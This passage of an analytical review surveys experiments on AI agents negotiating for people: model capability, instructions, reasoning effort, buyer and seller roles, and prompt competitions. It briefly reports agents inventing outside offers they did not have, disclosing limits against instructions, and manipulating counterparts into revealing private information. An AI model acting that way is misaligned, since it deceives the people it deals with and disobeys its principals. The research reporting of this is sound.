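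In some ways, noticing a disadvantage should have been easier here than in ordinary use, because participants could compare four results for the same goods, while a person who sells a bike through an agent sees one price. So many people with weaker agents would quite likely fail to notice. Anthropic's survey only weakly supports this, but it does show that losing a few dollars per deal did not make people clearly unhappy, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such an agent.

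### Instructions, and the book exchange

Anthropic also looked at whether telling an agent to bargain hard helped. Some participants had asked for friendly tactics, while others wanted their agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude read the interviews and judged which instructions were aggressive. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Buyers with aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778). Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, though it acknowledged some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

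The data from this market only weakly support that conclusion. People chose their own instructions, so Anthropic had to compare different people with different goods, which is much less precise than comparing one person's goods under two models. The approximate range for the effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid runs from $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes the $2.45 that Opus saved. Aggressive instructions also went with a 5.2-point higher chance of selling an item (p = 0.43), not far from the 6.6 points for Opus. The agents followed other instructions closely, as the cowboy example shows, so they were probably not ignoring requests to be tough.

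Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, tested instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their reading. A Claude agent then traded on their behalf for a book they would enjoy. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 201 employees took part. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked.

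Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This averages out most of the chance variation between runs, a clear improvement on the earlier experiment, which had four markets. But every run used the same people and books, so the results still depend on what these 201 employees happened to bring and like.

The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than the cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference, 0.12. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, also reports that the cooperative agents were twice as likely as the ruthless ones to accept a book that ranked lower for their own principal. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* explains that they sometimes did this so that everyone would get a book. Their instructions asked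 for this, so a principal may have been willing to accept part of the 0.02 loss.

The small effect of ruthlessness may not carry over to sales, where a ruthless agent can push for a better price. In the book exchange, the aim was to get a book the person would enjoy, so a ruthless agent could do little except refuse books it did not want. The experiment also compared only two sets of instructions, and neither seems to have taught the agents how to bargain.

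The 0.12 may also not measure what people themselves gained. As Loupia describes it, the score came from Claude's own ranking of the books. Participants had also ranked the ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal. Agent and principal put two books in the same order in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, against 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. But when an agent trades for a book it ranks higher, its principal would agree with the choice 61% of the time and disagree 39% of the time. If the score did come from Claude's ranking, only about a fifth of the gain would reach the person.

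On that basis, the gain from the upgrade would shrink from 0.12 on the agent's list to about 0.03 on the principal's. This rough estimate assumes that the score rises evenly with rank and that the agent is equally reliable for every pair, though it is probably more reliable when the person likes one book much more than the other. Still, the estimate fits Anthropic's conclusion that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The duplicate snowboard in the earlier experiment is an example of the same problem. The researchers suggest that a certification for agents could test whether an agent has understood its client. For someone trading through an agent, a longer conversation beforehand might help more than a better model, although Anthropic's published figures don't compare the two.

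### Limits of the two experiments

Project Deal randomized which model each person got, but not which deals took place. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates overstate their advantage in bargaining. For example, an Opus seller might have found a buyer who valued the ruby more, while a Haiku seller might have sold to the first person who asked. The owner would still gain, but from searching rather than haggling. The bike comparison avoids this problem because both sales had the same buyer.

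The participants in both experiments work for an AI company, and those in Project Deal volunteered. They are probably more comfortable than most people with letting Claude act for them, and may be more forgiving of its mistakes. Colleagues also have reasons to avoid hard bargains and to describe a deal as fair. This could make the measured gap between the models smaller, and people's satisfaction higher, than they would be among strangers. Nobody in either experiment was trying to manipulate the other side's agent, as a commercial seller might.

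Anthropic was also studying its own products, and a finding that the more powerful model gets better deals is convenient for it. Claude conducted the interviews, did the trading and classified the instructions. But the company published its statistical methods and less flattering results, including the invented story about moving house and the 11 people who preferred what Haiku got them. The direction of the main result also agrees with the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, who used other companies' models. The dollar amounts are less certain, because they come from one week in one office and the lower ends of their ranges are close to zero.

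Every negotiation in both experiments was between two Claude models. Agents built by the same company may share habits, such as splitting the difference, which settled the price of Celine's bike. A Haiku agent facing a stronger model from another company might lose more or less than these figures suggest.

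## Does more capability always mean a larger share?

In the simulated sales and the office markets, the agents haggled mostly over price. When they can also negotiate quantities, delivery dates or several goods, a skilled agent can also help its principal by finding terms that increase the total gain to be divided. The evidence that stronger models find better terms is fairly consistent. There is good evidence that they also keep a larger share of the gain when both agents come from the same company, but much weaker evidence when they don't.

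### A bigger total, less evenly divided

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models. They varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten), how far their interests conflicted, and how much reasoning text a model could write before it answered. They measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The rating reflects how much people like a model's answers in general, not how well it bargains.

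The agents played three games. They divided items that each side valued differently, negotiated the terms of a treaty, and, in participatory budgeting, decided together how to pay for shared projects.

An agent can earn a high payoff without exploiting the other side, because some deals are good for both. An exploitation index compares what each agent got with what a fair settlement would have given it. A Princeton thesis of the same title (2026) uses Nash's solution as the fair settlement for the first two games and Lindahl cost sharing for the budgeting game. Under Lindahl cost sharing, each party pays in proportion to what a project is worth to it. If a project costs 100 and is worth 120 to one party and 80 to the other, the first should pay 60 and the second 40. If the first party's agent got the 60 down to 45, it would have shifted 15 onto the other party.

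To see how the index works for items, suppose Ann's agent and Ben's agent have to divide a book, a lamp and a radio.

| Item | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 6 | 4 |
| Lamp | 3 | 3 |
| Radio | 1 | 3 |

Nash's solution gives Ann the book and Ben the lamp and the radio, because this division maximizes the product of their gains, at 6 × 6 = 36. If Ann's agent also gets her the lamp, she gains 9 and Ben gains 3. The total is still 12, so no value is lost, but Ann gets 3 more than the fair benchmark and Ben gets 3 less.

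In Zhang and colleagues' games, more capable agents captured more of the possible joint gain, and stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play happens within the range of current models. Both effects can occur in a single deal. Suppose two clumsy agents would have given Ben the book and Ann the lamp and the radio, a deal worth 4 to each. If Ann switches to a much better agent and the result is 9 for her and 3 for Ben, the total rises from 8 to 12 but Ben is worse off. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

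The effect of a capability gap also depends on the game. Outcomes in treaty bargaining were steadier across capability gaps than in the other two games. In the thesis, however, the signs of exploitation were strongest in treaty bargaining and item allocation, while the budgeting game suffered more from poor coordination when money was short. Both findings could be true if strong treaty negotiators take an excess share that stays fairly constant as the gap widens, but the ranking of the games looks unsettled.

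When the parties' interests conflicted strongly, more capability no longer brought steady gains. A plausible reason is that parties who want the same things have little extra value to discover. Preliminary results suggest that in groups of more than two, stronger agents keep their advantage and sometimes increase it, by building coalitions or by steering the group towards an obvious settlement.

### A contract with a known best answer

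Liang and Xu quantified both effects in their supply-contract negotiations, because they could calculate the best possible contract. A retailer buys goods to resell at $60 each from a seller who makes them for $30 each. Unsold goods are worth nothing. The retailer knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment, and if they have no deal after ten rounds, both earn nothing.

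When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. The 80th unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60 about half the time, so it just breaks even and any further unit would lose money. Because sales sometimes fall short, 80 units bring in about $4,561 on average. They cost $2,400 to make, which leaves $2,161 for the two firms to share. Any payment between $2,400 and $4,561 gives both a profit. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the firms have about $961 to share. A retailer that expects high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then settle for a smaller payment.

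Liang and Xu compared the agents with a calculated equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side, given what it knows, could do better by changing its own strategy. They began with self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so capability here means a model's tier in its vendor's range.

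Flagships captured 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. The shortfall was roughly $20 per negotiation for flagships and $140 for baseline models. Flagships fell short only because they ordered slightly wrong quantities. Slightly more than half of the baseline models' shortfall came from failed negotiations and loss-making deals.

The baseline models are also older, and two of the three don't reason before answering, so the tiers differ in several ways at once. Google's baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, captured 98.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6%. A comparison within Alibaba's Qwen3 family involves fewer of these differences. The version with 14 billion parameters captured 94.1%, the one with 32 billion captured 96.1%, and the much larger Qwen3-Max captured 98.7%.

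Flagships bargained for 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for baseline models. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, their advantage disappears, and flagships are left with 65.3% of the possible surplus and baseline models with 65.4%. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the delay probably matters only where a person has to approve each step or prices are moving quickly.

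Liang and Xu conclude that more capable agents create more value and that patience determines how it is divided. Capability accounts for 66% of the variation in efficiency that their experimental factors explain, but only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The 8% comes from self-play, where neither side has a capability advantage, so it is weak evidence about how an advantage affects the split.

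### What a better model earns within one family

Liang and Xu created a capability gap by pairing OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Each row below averages 240 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 | 41.9% |
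| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 | 37.9% |

GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. That comparison changes both the seller and the buyer, but someone choosing an agent needs to know how much an upgrade adds against the same opponent. For a seller, moving from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 added $154 (20%) against a GPT-5-mini buyer and $247 (36%) against a GPT-5.2 buyer. For a buyer, the same upgrade added $169 (26%) against a GPT-5-mini seller but only $45 (8%) against a GPT-5.2 seller.

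The last of these gains might be chance. Shares varied widely between negotiations, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in this experiment, so luck alone could produce a difference of about 2.7 points between two groups of 240. The other three gains are much too large to be chance. The pattern resembles what Zhu and colleagues found in simulated sales, where a weak agent cost sellers more than buyers.

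The table contains a real case of Ann and Ben's problem. Suppose the buyer and seller both start with GPT-5-mini agents. If the buyer upgrades to GPT-5.2, the total rises by $72 and the buyer gains $169, so the seller's profit falls by $97. If the seller upgrades instead, the total rises by $61 and the buyer loses $93, so the seller gains $154. In both cases, more than half of the upgrading side's gain comes from the other side.

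One result seems to contradict the rest. When Liang and Xu raised the retail price from $60 to $120, GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $2,782 as a buyer, including its many failed and loss-making deals, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buying agent does not necessarily earn more for its principal. But each model was buying from a copy of itself, and GPT-4o-mini buyers got about two thirds of the surplus against GPT-4o-mini sellers. A fair test of which is the better buyer would have both models face the same seller.

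### When the models come from different companies

When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91%, or $1,405 against the seller's $131. Because the same model plays both sides, these figures measure whether it bargains better as a buyer or as a seller, not how strong it is.

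Liang and Xu then had the three flagships bargain with one another (cross-play). The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for every combination, including self-play.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the worst seller against every buyer. It kept 34% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini-3-Pro, an average of 27%. Liang and Xu describe it as highly capable and conclude that a vendor's bargaining profile can matter more than capability.

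Qwen3-Max's results as a buyer are also strong, though Liang and Xu emphasize them less. Against each of the three sellers, it got a larger share and more dollars than either of the other buyers. They name Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer in cross-play because it averaged 67%, against 60% for Qwen3-Max. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes its purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max's does not. On these figures, a firm that only buys would have done best with Qwen3-Max. A firm that only sells would have done best with GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro, which were too close to separate. A firm that buys and sells equally often would have done best with Gemini-3-Pro, which came out ahead of each rival when the two took turns as buyer and seller.

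Liang and Xu ranked models by their place in each vendor's range, not on a common test, so the three flagships may not be equally capable. If Qwen3-Max were weaker overall, that would explain its poor selling, but not why it was also the best buyer. It seems to lean strongly towards the buyer's side, whether it is buying or selling.

It is less clear whether the lean belongs to the vendor or to the particular model. Alibaba's three models ranged from 53% to 91% in self-play, a wider spread than the 30 points between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's. The smallest, Qwen2.5-14B, was at 53%, about the same as Gemini-3-Pro. Liang and Xu report that the order of the vendors persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, without messages. That holds for the flagships, but OpenAI's average rose to about 52% and Google's fell to about 46%, so those two changed places. The Qwen3 models kept their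 buyer-friendly lean. Differences in training data or feedback could produce such habits, but the experiment cannot identify the cause.

### Does extra reasoning buy a better deal?

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user can often set how much of this they do. Studies seem to disagree about whether more reasoning helps the same model bargain better. Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably bring bargaining gains. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reported large improvements from switching reasoning on. GPT-5 scored 61.1 out of 100 without reasoning and 92.5 with it, at almost four times the cost. Claude-4 gained 24 points, and Qwen-3 gained 56.

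Much of the disagreement comes from what the Potsdam score measures. Each model played with a copy of itself in three games, and none of the scores rewarded one player for beating the other. In *Clean Up*, the players move objects around two grids until the grids match, so their interests don't conflict. In *Deal or No Deal*, they divide items, and both get nothing if their final proposals clash. In half of those rounds, the researchers asked the players to maximize their combined score. In the other half, each player tried to maximize its own score, but the researchers scored how efficient the agreement was.

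*Air Balloon Survival* comes closest to a conflict, because the two players want to keep different items on a sinking balloon. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two players' results, an average that stays low when either result is low. If one player gets 100% of the maximum and the other gets 20%, the score is 33. If both get 60%, it is 60. An agent that exploited its partner would therefore lower its own model's score. All three games also penalize breaking format rules. Hakimov and colleagues thus found that reasoning helps two agents follow instructions and reach a good joint agreement, but they did not test whether it wins one agent a larger share.

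Liang and Xu's test of GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort has a similar limit. Both agents always had the same setting, so any advantage from thinking harder than one's opponent would have cancelled out. Higher effort shortened negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, while joint profit stayed at 97 to 98% of the maximum. The buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the advantage of thinking harder than one's opponent, because their games measured what stronger agents took from weaker ones.

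*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares model size with reasoning effort. In its bargaining task, two players claim items in a single move and lose points when they claim the same item. Of two models from the same family, the one with 120 billion parameters did better than the one with 20 billion, both for itself and for the pair. A higher reasoning level improved neither result.

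These findings fit together if reasoning mainly helps models calculate and keep to the rules. Switching it on can let a model do arithmetic it would otherwise fail, but extra effort after that improves little. Reasoning can also make results worse. A Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model's output scored 15.1 in the Potsdam games, against 35.7 for the ordinary version, and its reasoning often repeated itself. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers agents' tasks in general, reports that agents on higher settings fail some tasks that they solve on lower ones, even when the overall score improves. A principal has good reason to prefer a model that reasons, partly because models without reasoning made most of the loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's experiment, but the case for paying for the highest setting is weak.

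### Do agents do better as buyers or as sellers?

The studies conflict on whether agents generally do better as buyers or as sellers. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more of the surplus as sellers. Hakimov and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues (2024) in which agents did much worse as buyers. But in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers won 53.5% of the 1,737 rounds and sellers won 41.0%. Liang and Xu cite a study by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which buyers' agents outperformed suppliers' agents, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that sellers conceded more readily than buyers.

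Some of these differences are smaller than they look. In the 1,737 rounds, a price of 50 counted as a draw. The average price was 41.35 when buyers won and 59.53 when sellers won. Buyers won more often, but sellers won by slightly more, so the average price across all rounds works out to about 49.3 and the money was split almost evenly. The sellers' advantage in *TERMS-Bench* was consistent but also small, with a median of 0.037 on its surplus measure.

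The choice of models matters more. GPT-4o-mini was the only model in *TERMS-Bench* that did better as a buyer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where possible prices ran from $225,000 to $235,000, it reached the buyer's best price in three of six scenarios, while GPT-4.1-nano reached the seller's best price in four. A study that included more models that do better in one role would find a general advantage for that role. The role in which a model does better can also change with the setting. In Liang and Xu's self-play, GPT-4o-mini buyers got 40% of the surplus when the retail price was $60 and 67% when it was $120.

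What each side knows can matter even more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in sales where only one party had certain information. When only the seller was informed, the buyer finished ahead by 17 to 41 points of the surplus, depending on the model, and when only the buyer was informed, the seller did better. Theory predicts that the informed party should benefit. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* similarly found that the informed side often got less in return for its concessions. An agent that knows more may give more away, perhaps because it reveals what it knows or tries too hard to be fair. If so, a test in which sellers know more would make buyers look more skilled than they are.

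The pattern does not always hold. In Liang and Xu's game, only the buyer had private information, and Qwen3-Max buyers still took nearly everything from Qwen3-Max sellers. So a claim that agents are better buyers, or better sellers, means little unless it specifies the model, the information each side had, and whether the researchers counted wins or money.

### What a capability gap predicts

If two agents come from the same model family, the stronger one will probably earn more whichever side it is on. GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus earned more than Claude Haiku in Anthropic's office market. Zhu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models also tended to do better in both roles as their size increased. Models from one family share many habits, so a difference in capability is more likely to decide the result. The size of the gain is harder to predict, since the same upgrade in OpenAI's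 range raised profit by anywhere from 8% to 36%.

Between models from different families, how well capability predicts the larger share depends on how wide the capability gap is. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, where the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, general test scores tracked negotiating performance closely. Zhang and colleagues also covered a wide range with their 30 models. When the gap is this wide, capability is a fair guide to which model gets the better deal.

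Among models of similar strength, capability is a poor guide to which one gets the larger share. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 games, and the full tournament could tell apart 38 of the 45 pairs. On the negotiation games, nine of the ten models were within 27 rating points of each other, and no pair among those nine was clearly different. With a 27-point gap, the top model of the nine would be expected to beat the bottom one about 54% of the time. The outcome can instead depend on which particular models are bargaining, as it did among Liang and Xu's three flagships. Replacing a Gemini-3-Pro seller with Qwen3-Max gave a GPT-5.2 buyer another 23 points of the surplus, more than GPT-5-mini sellers gave up in the same position.

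For a firm choosing an agent, this makes the role as important as the model's general ranking. Liang and Xu advise simulating the exact pairing before delegating, which is practical for a firm that controls both sides, such as a corporate group whose subsidiaries trade with each other. Most firms won't know which model the other side uses, so they would have to test each candidate against several models and choose one that performs reasonably well against all of them in the role they need. They would also have to repeat the tests after each update, because Liang and Xu expect the specific shares to change as vendors release new versions.

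## What do winning agents do differently, and can instructions make up for a weaker model?

People who let an agent bargain for them cannot choose the other side's model, and cost may limit the choice of their own, but they can still write the instructions. How much the instructions help depends on which bargaining moves determine the price, how well language models make those moves by default, and how much a prompt changes them.

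### How the moves turn into money

The chair from the earlier example is worth $30 to its seller and $70 to its buyer. Suppose the seller opens at $65, the buyer opens at $35, and each concedes at the same rate. They meet at $50. If the seller opens at $80 instead, they meet at $57.50. The higher opening offer moves $7.50 from the buyer to the seller, provided the buyer doesn't leave.

The pace of concessions also affects the price. If a seller opens at $80 and comes down $5 a round, while a buyer opens at $35 and goes up $10 a round, they meet at $65 after three rounds. If they swap rates, they meet at $50.

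A seller can hold out more easily if she keeps her limit private, and also if she has another offer, but each helps only if she is willing to walk away. A buyer who expects her to accept anything in the end can wait.

### Opening offers and generic prices

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six then-current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each bargained with a copy of itself 100 times. The item cost the seller 20 to 40 units of play money and was worth 60 to 80 to the buyer, and the seller always spoke first. After rescaling, the opening offer predicted about 61% of the variation in Claude's final prices (a correlation of 0.78) and 83% in Gemini's (0.91).

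Final prices stayed close to the opening offers, so the rest of the conversation did little to change them. Ríos and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. Because the models chose their own opening offers, the correlation between opening offers and final prices doesn't prove that a higher opening would have raised the price.

The sellers also chose their opening prices poorly. Sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same few prices, especially 50. Every buyer in this experiment would have paid at least 60, so a seller who opened at 50 gave up at least 10 units. The sellers knew only their own costs, but they could have opened higher and come down.

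This habit may also explain why the larger share shifted from sellers to buyers as the researchers widened the gap between the two limits from 10 to 90 units. The shift came at about 50 units for Claude and 65 for Gemini. A seller who asks for a standard price whatever the buyer might pay leaves most of any extra surplus to the buyer.

Capable models still had these habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most overall when the six models played one another, but its final prices followed its opening offers more closely than Claude's did.

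### Conceding, and ignoring a strong position

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000, so any deal created a $10,000 surplus. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. In the table, a side's anchor is the price at the center of its curve. They calculated the seller's share from the median price.

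| Negotiators | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Median price | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | $229,500 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $225,000 | $227,500 | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | $226,500 | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $228,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $227,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

People settled in the middle, but the models' buyers centered their offers on the seller's minimum, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers usually gave in completely. A buyer could not have done better than $225,000, so the buyers' anchors were not the failure to assert value that *LLM Rationalis?* describes. The sellers bargained badly. On three of the four models, they often disclosed their minimum early despite instructions not to.

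The curves also give a measure of pace. The formula is

offer in round x = d + b · tanh(a·x − c),

where d is the anchor, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, a is how quickly the offers change, and c is when they change. Most of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/a rounds. The researchers' rigidity index is the share of the negotiation outside that window. Human sellers scored 0.72 over an average of 5.6 rounds, so they made most of their concessions within about a round and a half and otherwise held firm. The models' sellers scored between 0.56 and 0.74, much like people. The buyers differed more, with people at 0.64 and the models between 0.008 and 0.39.

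The low scores don't show that these buyers gave in too easily, and the prices are better evidence than the index. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored 0.008, but it started around $225,000 and usually bought at $225,000. If a buyer hardly moves, its offers form a nearly flat curve, which the index can treat as slow, steady conceding. A curve with four adjustable numbers can also fit almost any sequence of five or six offers.

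The same study then strengthened or weakened the position of one or both sides by changing their outside options and time pressure. Prices mostly did not reflect these changes. When the prompt included details of the house and neighborhood, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, while GPT-4.1-mini's was $232,500 in both cases. Without those details, both models settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. In Rubinstein's theory, a modest outside option need not change the price, but time pressure should, and a weak seller should never get more than a strong one.

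Some agents also invented alternatives they did not have. o4-mini did so in 7% of negotiations and people did so in 3%.

Larger experiments by Zhu and colleagues found that better models negotiate better. *LLM Rationalis?* concludes that they do not, but its four models are too small and too similar to show that. The paper does show that an agent can fail to use a strong position written in its prompt.

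Language models also seem reluctant to reject offers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents that calculated their offers statistically bargained aggressively and often rejected proposals. People made concessions out of fairness. Language models made cautious offers and accepted most proposals. Total surplus could be similar despite these differences, so a principal who checks only whether deals are closing may not notice that the agent rarely rejects an offer.

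### A competition between prompts

Better instructions might help models that bargain poorly by default. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues tested this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) by inviting people to write prompts for negotiating agents. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries, and about 31% reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, at a setting that kept its answers fairly predictable, so differences in results came mainly from the prompts.

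Entrants practiced on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted a prompt for an unseen negotiation over a used table. After getting their results, they had five days to practice again, this time with a rental contract as well. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, so each had about 390 negotiations per scenario. All rounds together included 180,098 negotiations.

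Vaccaro and colleagues scored four things:

- **Value claimed** was the agent's gain over its outside option in a price negotiation, and its points in the contract negotiations. No deal scored zero on price, and 500 of a possible 3,500 points on a contract.
- **Value created** was both sides' points added together, in the contract negotiations only.
- **Subjective value** was the counterpart's rating of the outcome, the process, the fairness and the relationship.
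- **Efficiency** was the number of messages, with fewer being better.

GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One researcher checked a sample of these ratings.

Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more points in the contract negotiations, claimed more value on price, created more value and left counterparts more satisfied. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Warmth therefore helped mostly because warm agents closed more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they had longer conversations and failed to reach a deal more often, and the better terms didn't make up for the lost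 deals.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away, so it struggled even to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on value claimed, value created and the counterpart's satisfaction.

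The overall winner, NegoMate, depended more on preparation than on manner. Its prompt told it to work out, before negotiating, its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. The prompt that earned the most points in the contract negotiations did the same and also told the agent to keep this analysis to itself. Some other agents manipulated their counterparts into revealing private information, which helped the manipulators claim value but left their counterparts dissatisfied.

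The result on warmth calls for caution because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. With so many negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The satisfaction ratings came from AI counterparts and had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, so they are only a moderate guide to how people would feel.

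Each failed negotiation was also final. In an open market, an agent that fails with one buyer can try another, so toughness would do it less harm than it did here. Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will probably stay even if the other is rude.

### The same goal, very different results

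The competition attracted people interested in negotiation and AI. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked whether people would also get different results when they all had the same objective. Participants wrote a buyer's prompt and a seller's prompt for the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. If they made no deal, neither got any of it.

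Each participant's bonus was the average surplus of their two agents divided by 1,000. Splitting the surplus evenly in both roles would earn $2, and taking all of it would earn $4. Because the bonus depended only on surplus, participants had no reason to accept a worse price out of caution or taste. They saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many simulations as they liked before submitting. Other participants bargained over the same car in person, in real time and with similar rewards.

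The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who bargained directly, even though a shared model could have made everyone's bargaining more alike. Many negotiations ended with an even split, and many ended with no surplus.

Imas and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in results they could predict. Participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 16.9%, although the agents had no access to this information. The researchers also converted the text of each prompt into a long set of numbers that represents its meaning, and these numbers explained 63%. That figure may be somewhat high, because a long set of numbers can also fit some variation that is due to chance. Even so, most of the variation seems to have come from what people wrote.

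The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency," and they warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Someone bad at haggling could once hire a better negotiator or avoid haggling. With an agent, the same person might bargain more often and lose a little each time because of a vague prompt. Some differences between groups were the reverse of those in direct bargaining, so the people who lose through agents may not be those who lose now.

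### Writing patience into the prompt

The entrants in these studies could write any instructions they liked, but Liang and Xu varied one specific part of the prompt, the discount factor, which sets an agent's patience. They found that patience had the strongest influence on who got the surplus in their supply-contract negotiations. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their experimental factors explained. Model capability, the level of demand and which side proposed first together accounted for the other 10%.

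The researchers used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to a statistical model in every possible order and credits each with its average contribution. The method treats the factors evenly, but its results depend on how widely the experiment varied each one. Suppose moving patience from its lowest to its highest setting changes the buyer's share by 30 points, and doing the same with capability changes it by 10. Variation grows with the square of the difference, so patience accounts for 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%, of the variation. If the researchers had chosen patience settings closer together, so that they changed the share by only 10 points, patience would account for half, even though the agents were the same.

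Capability also had little chance to matter in this comparison because each model bargained only against a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini swapped buyer and seller roles, the buyer's share moved by about 17 points.

The 90% also excludes variation that no factor explained. If the standard deviation of about 30 points from the experiment with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini applied to the example above, patience would explain about a fifth of the total variation. Patience would still be worth setting carefully, but it would not determine the result of any single negotiation.

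The effect is in the direction Rubinstein's theory predicts, with the more patient side getting more. But Liang and Xu told each agent both sides' discount factors. In a real negotiation, the other side would not know an agent's discount factor and might not believe it if told. If both principals ask for a patient agent, the advantage cancels out and the negotiation still takes extra rounds. The best setting also varied by role and model, so a principal can't simply choose the highest.

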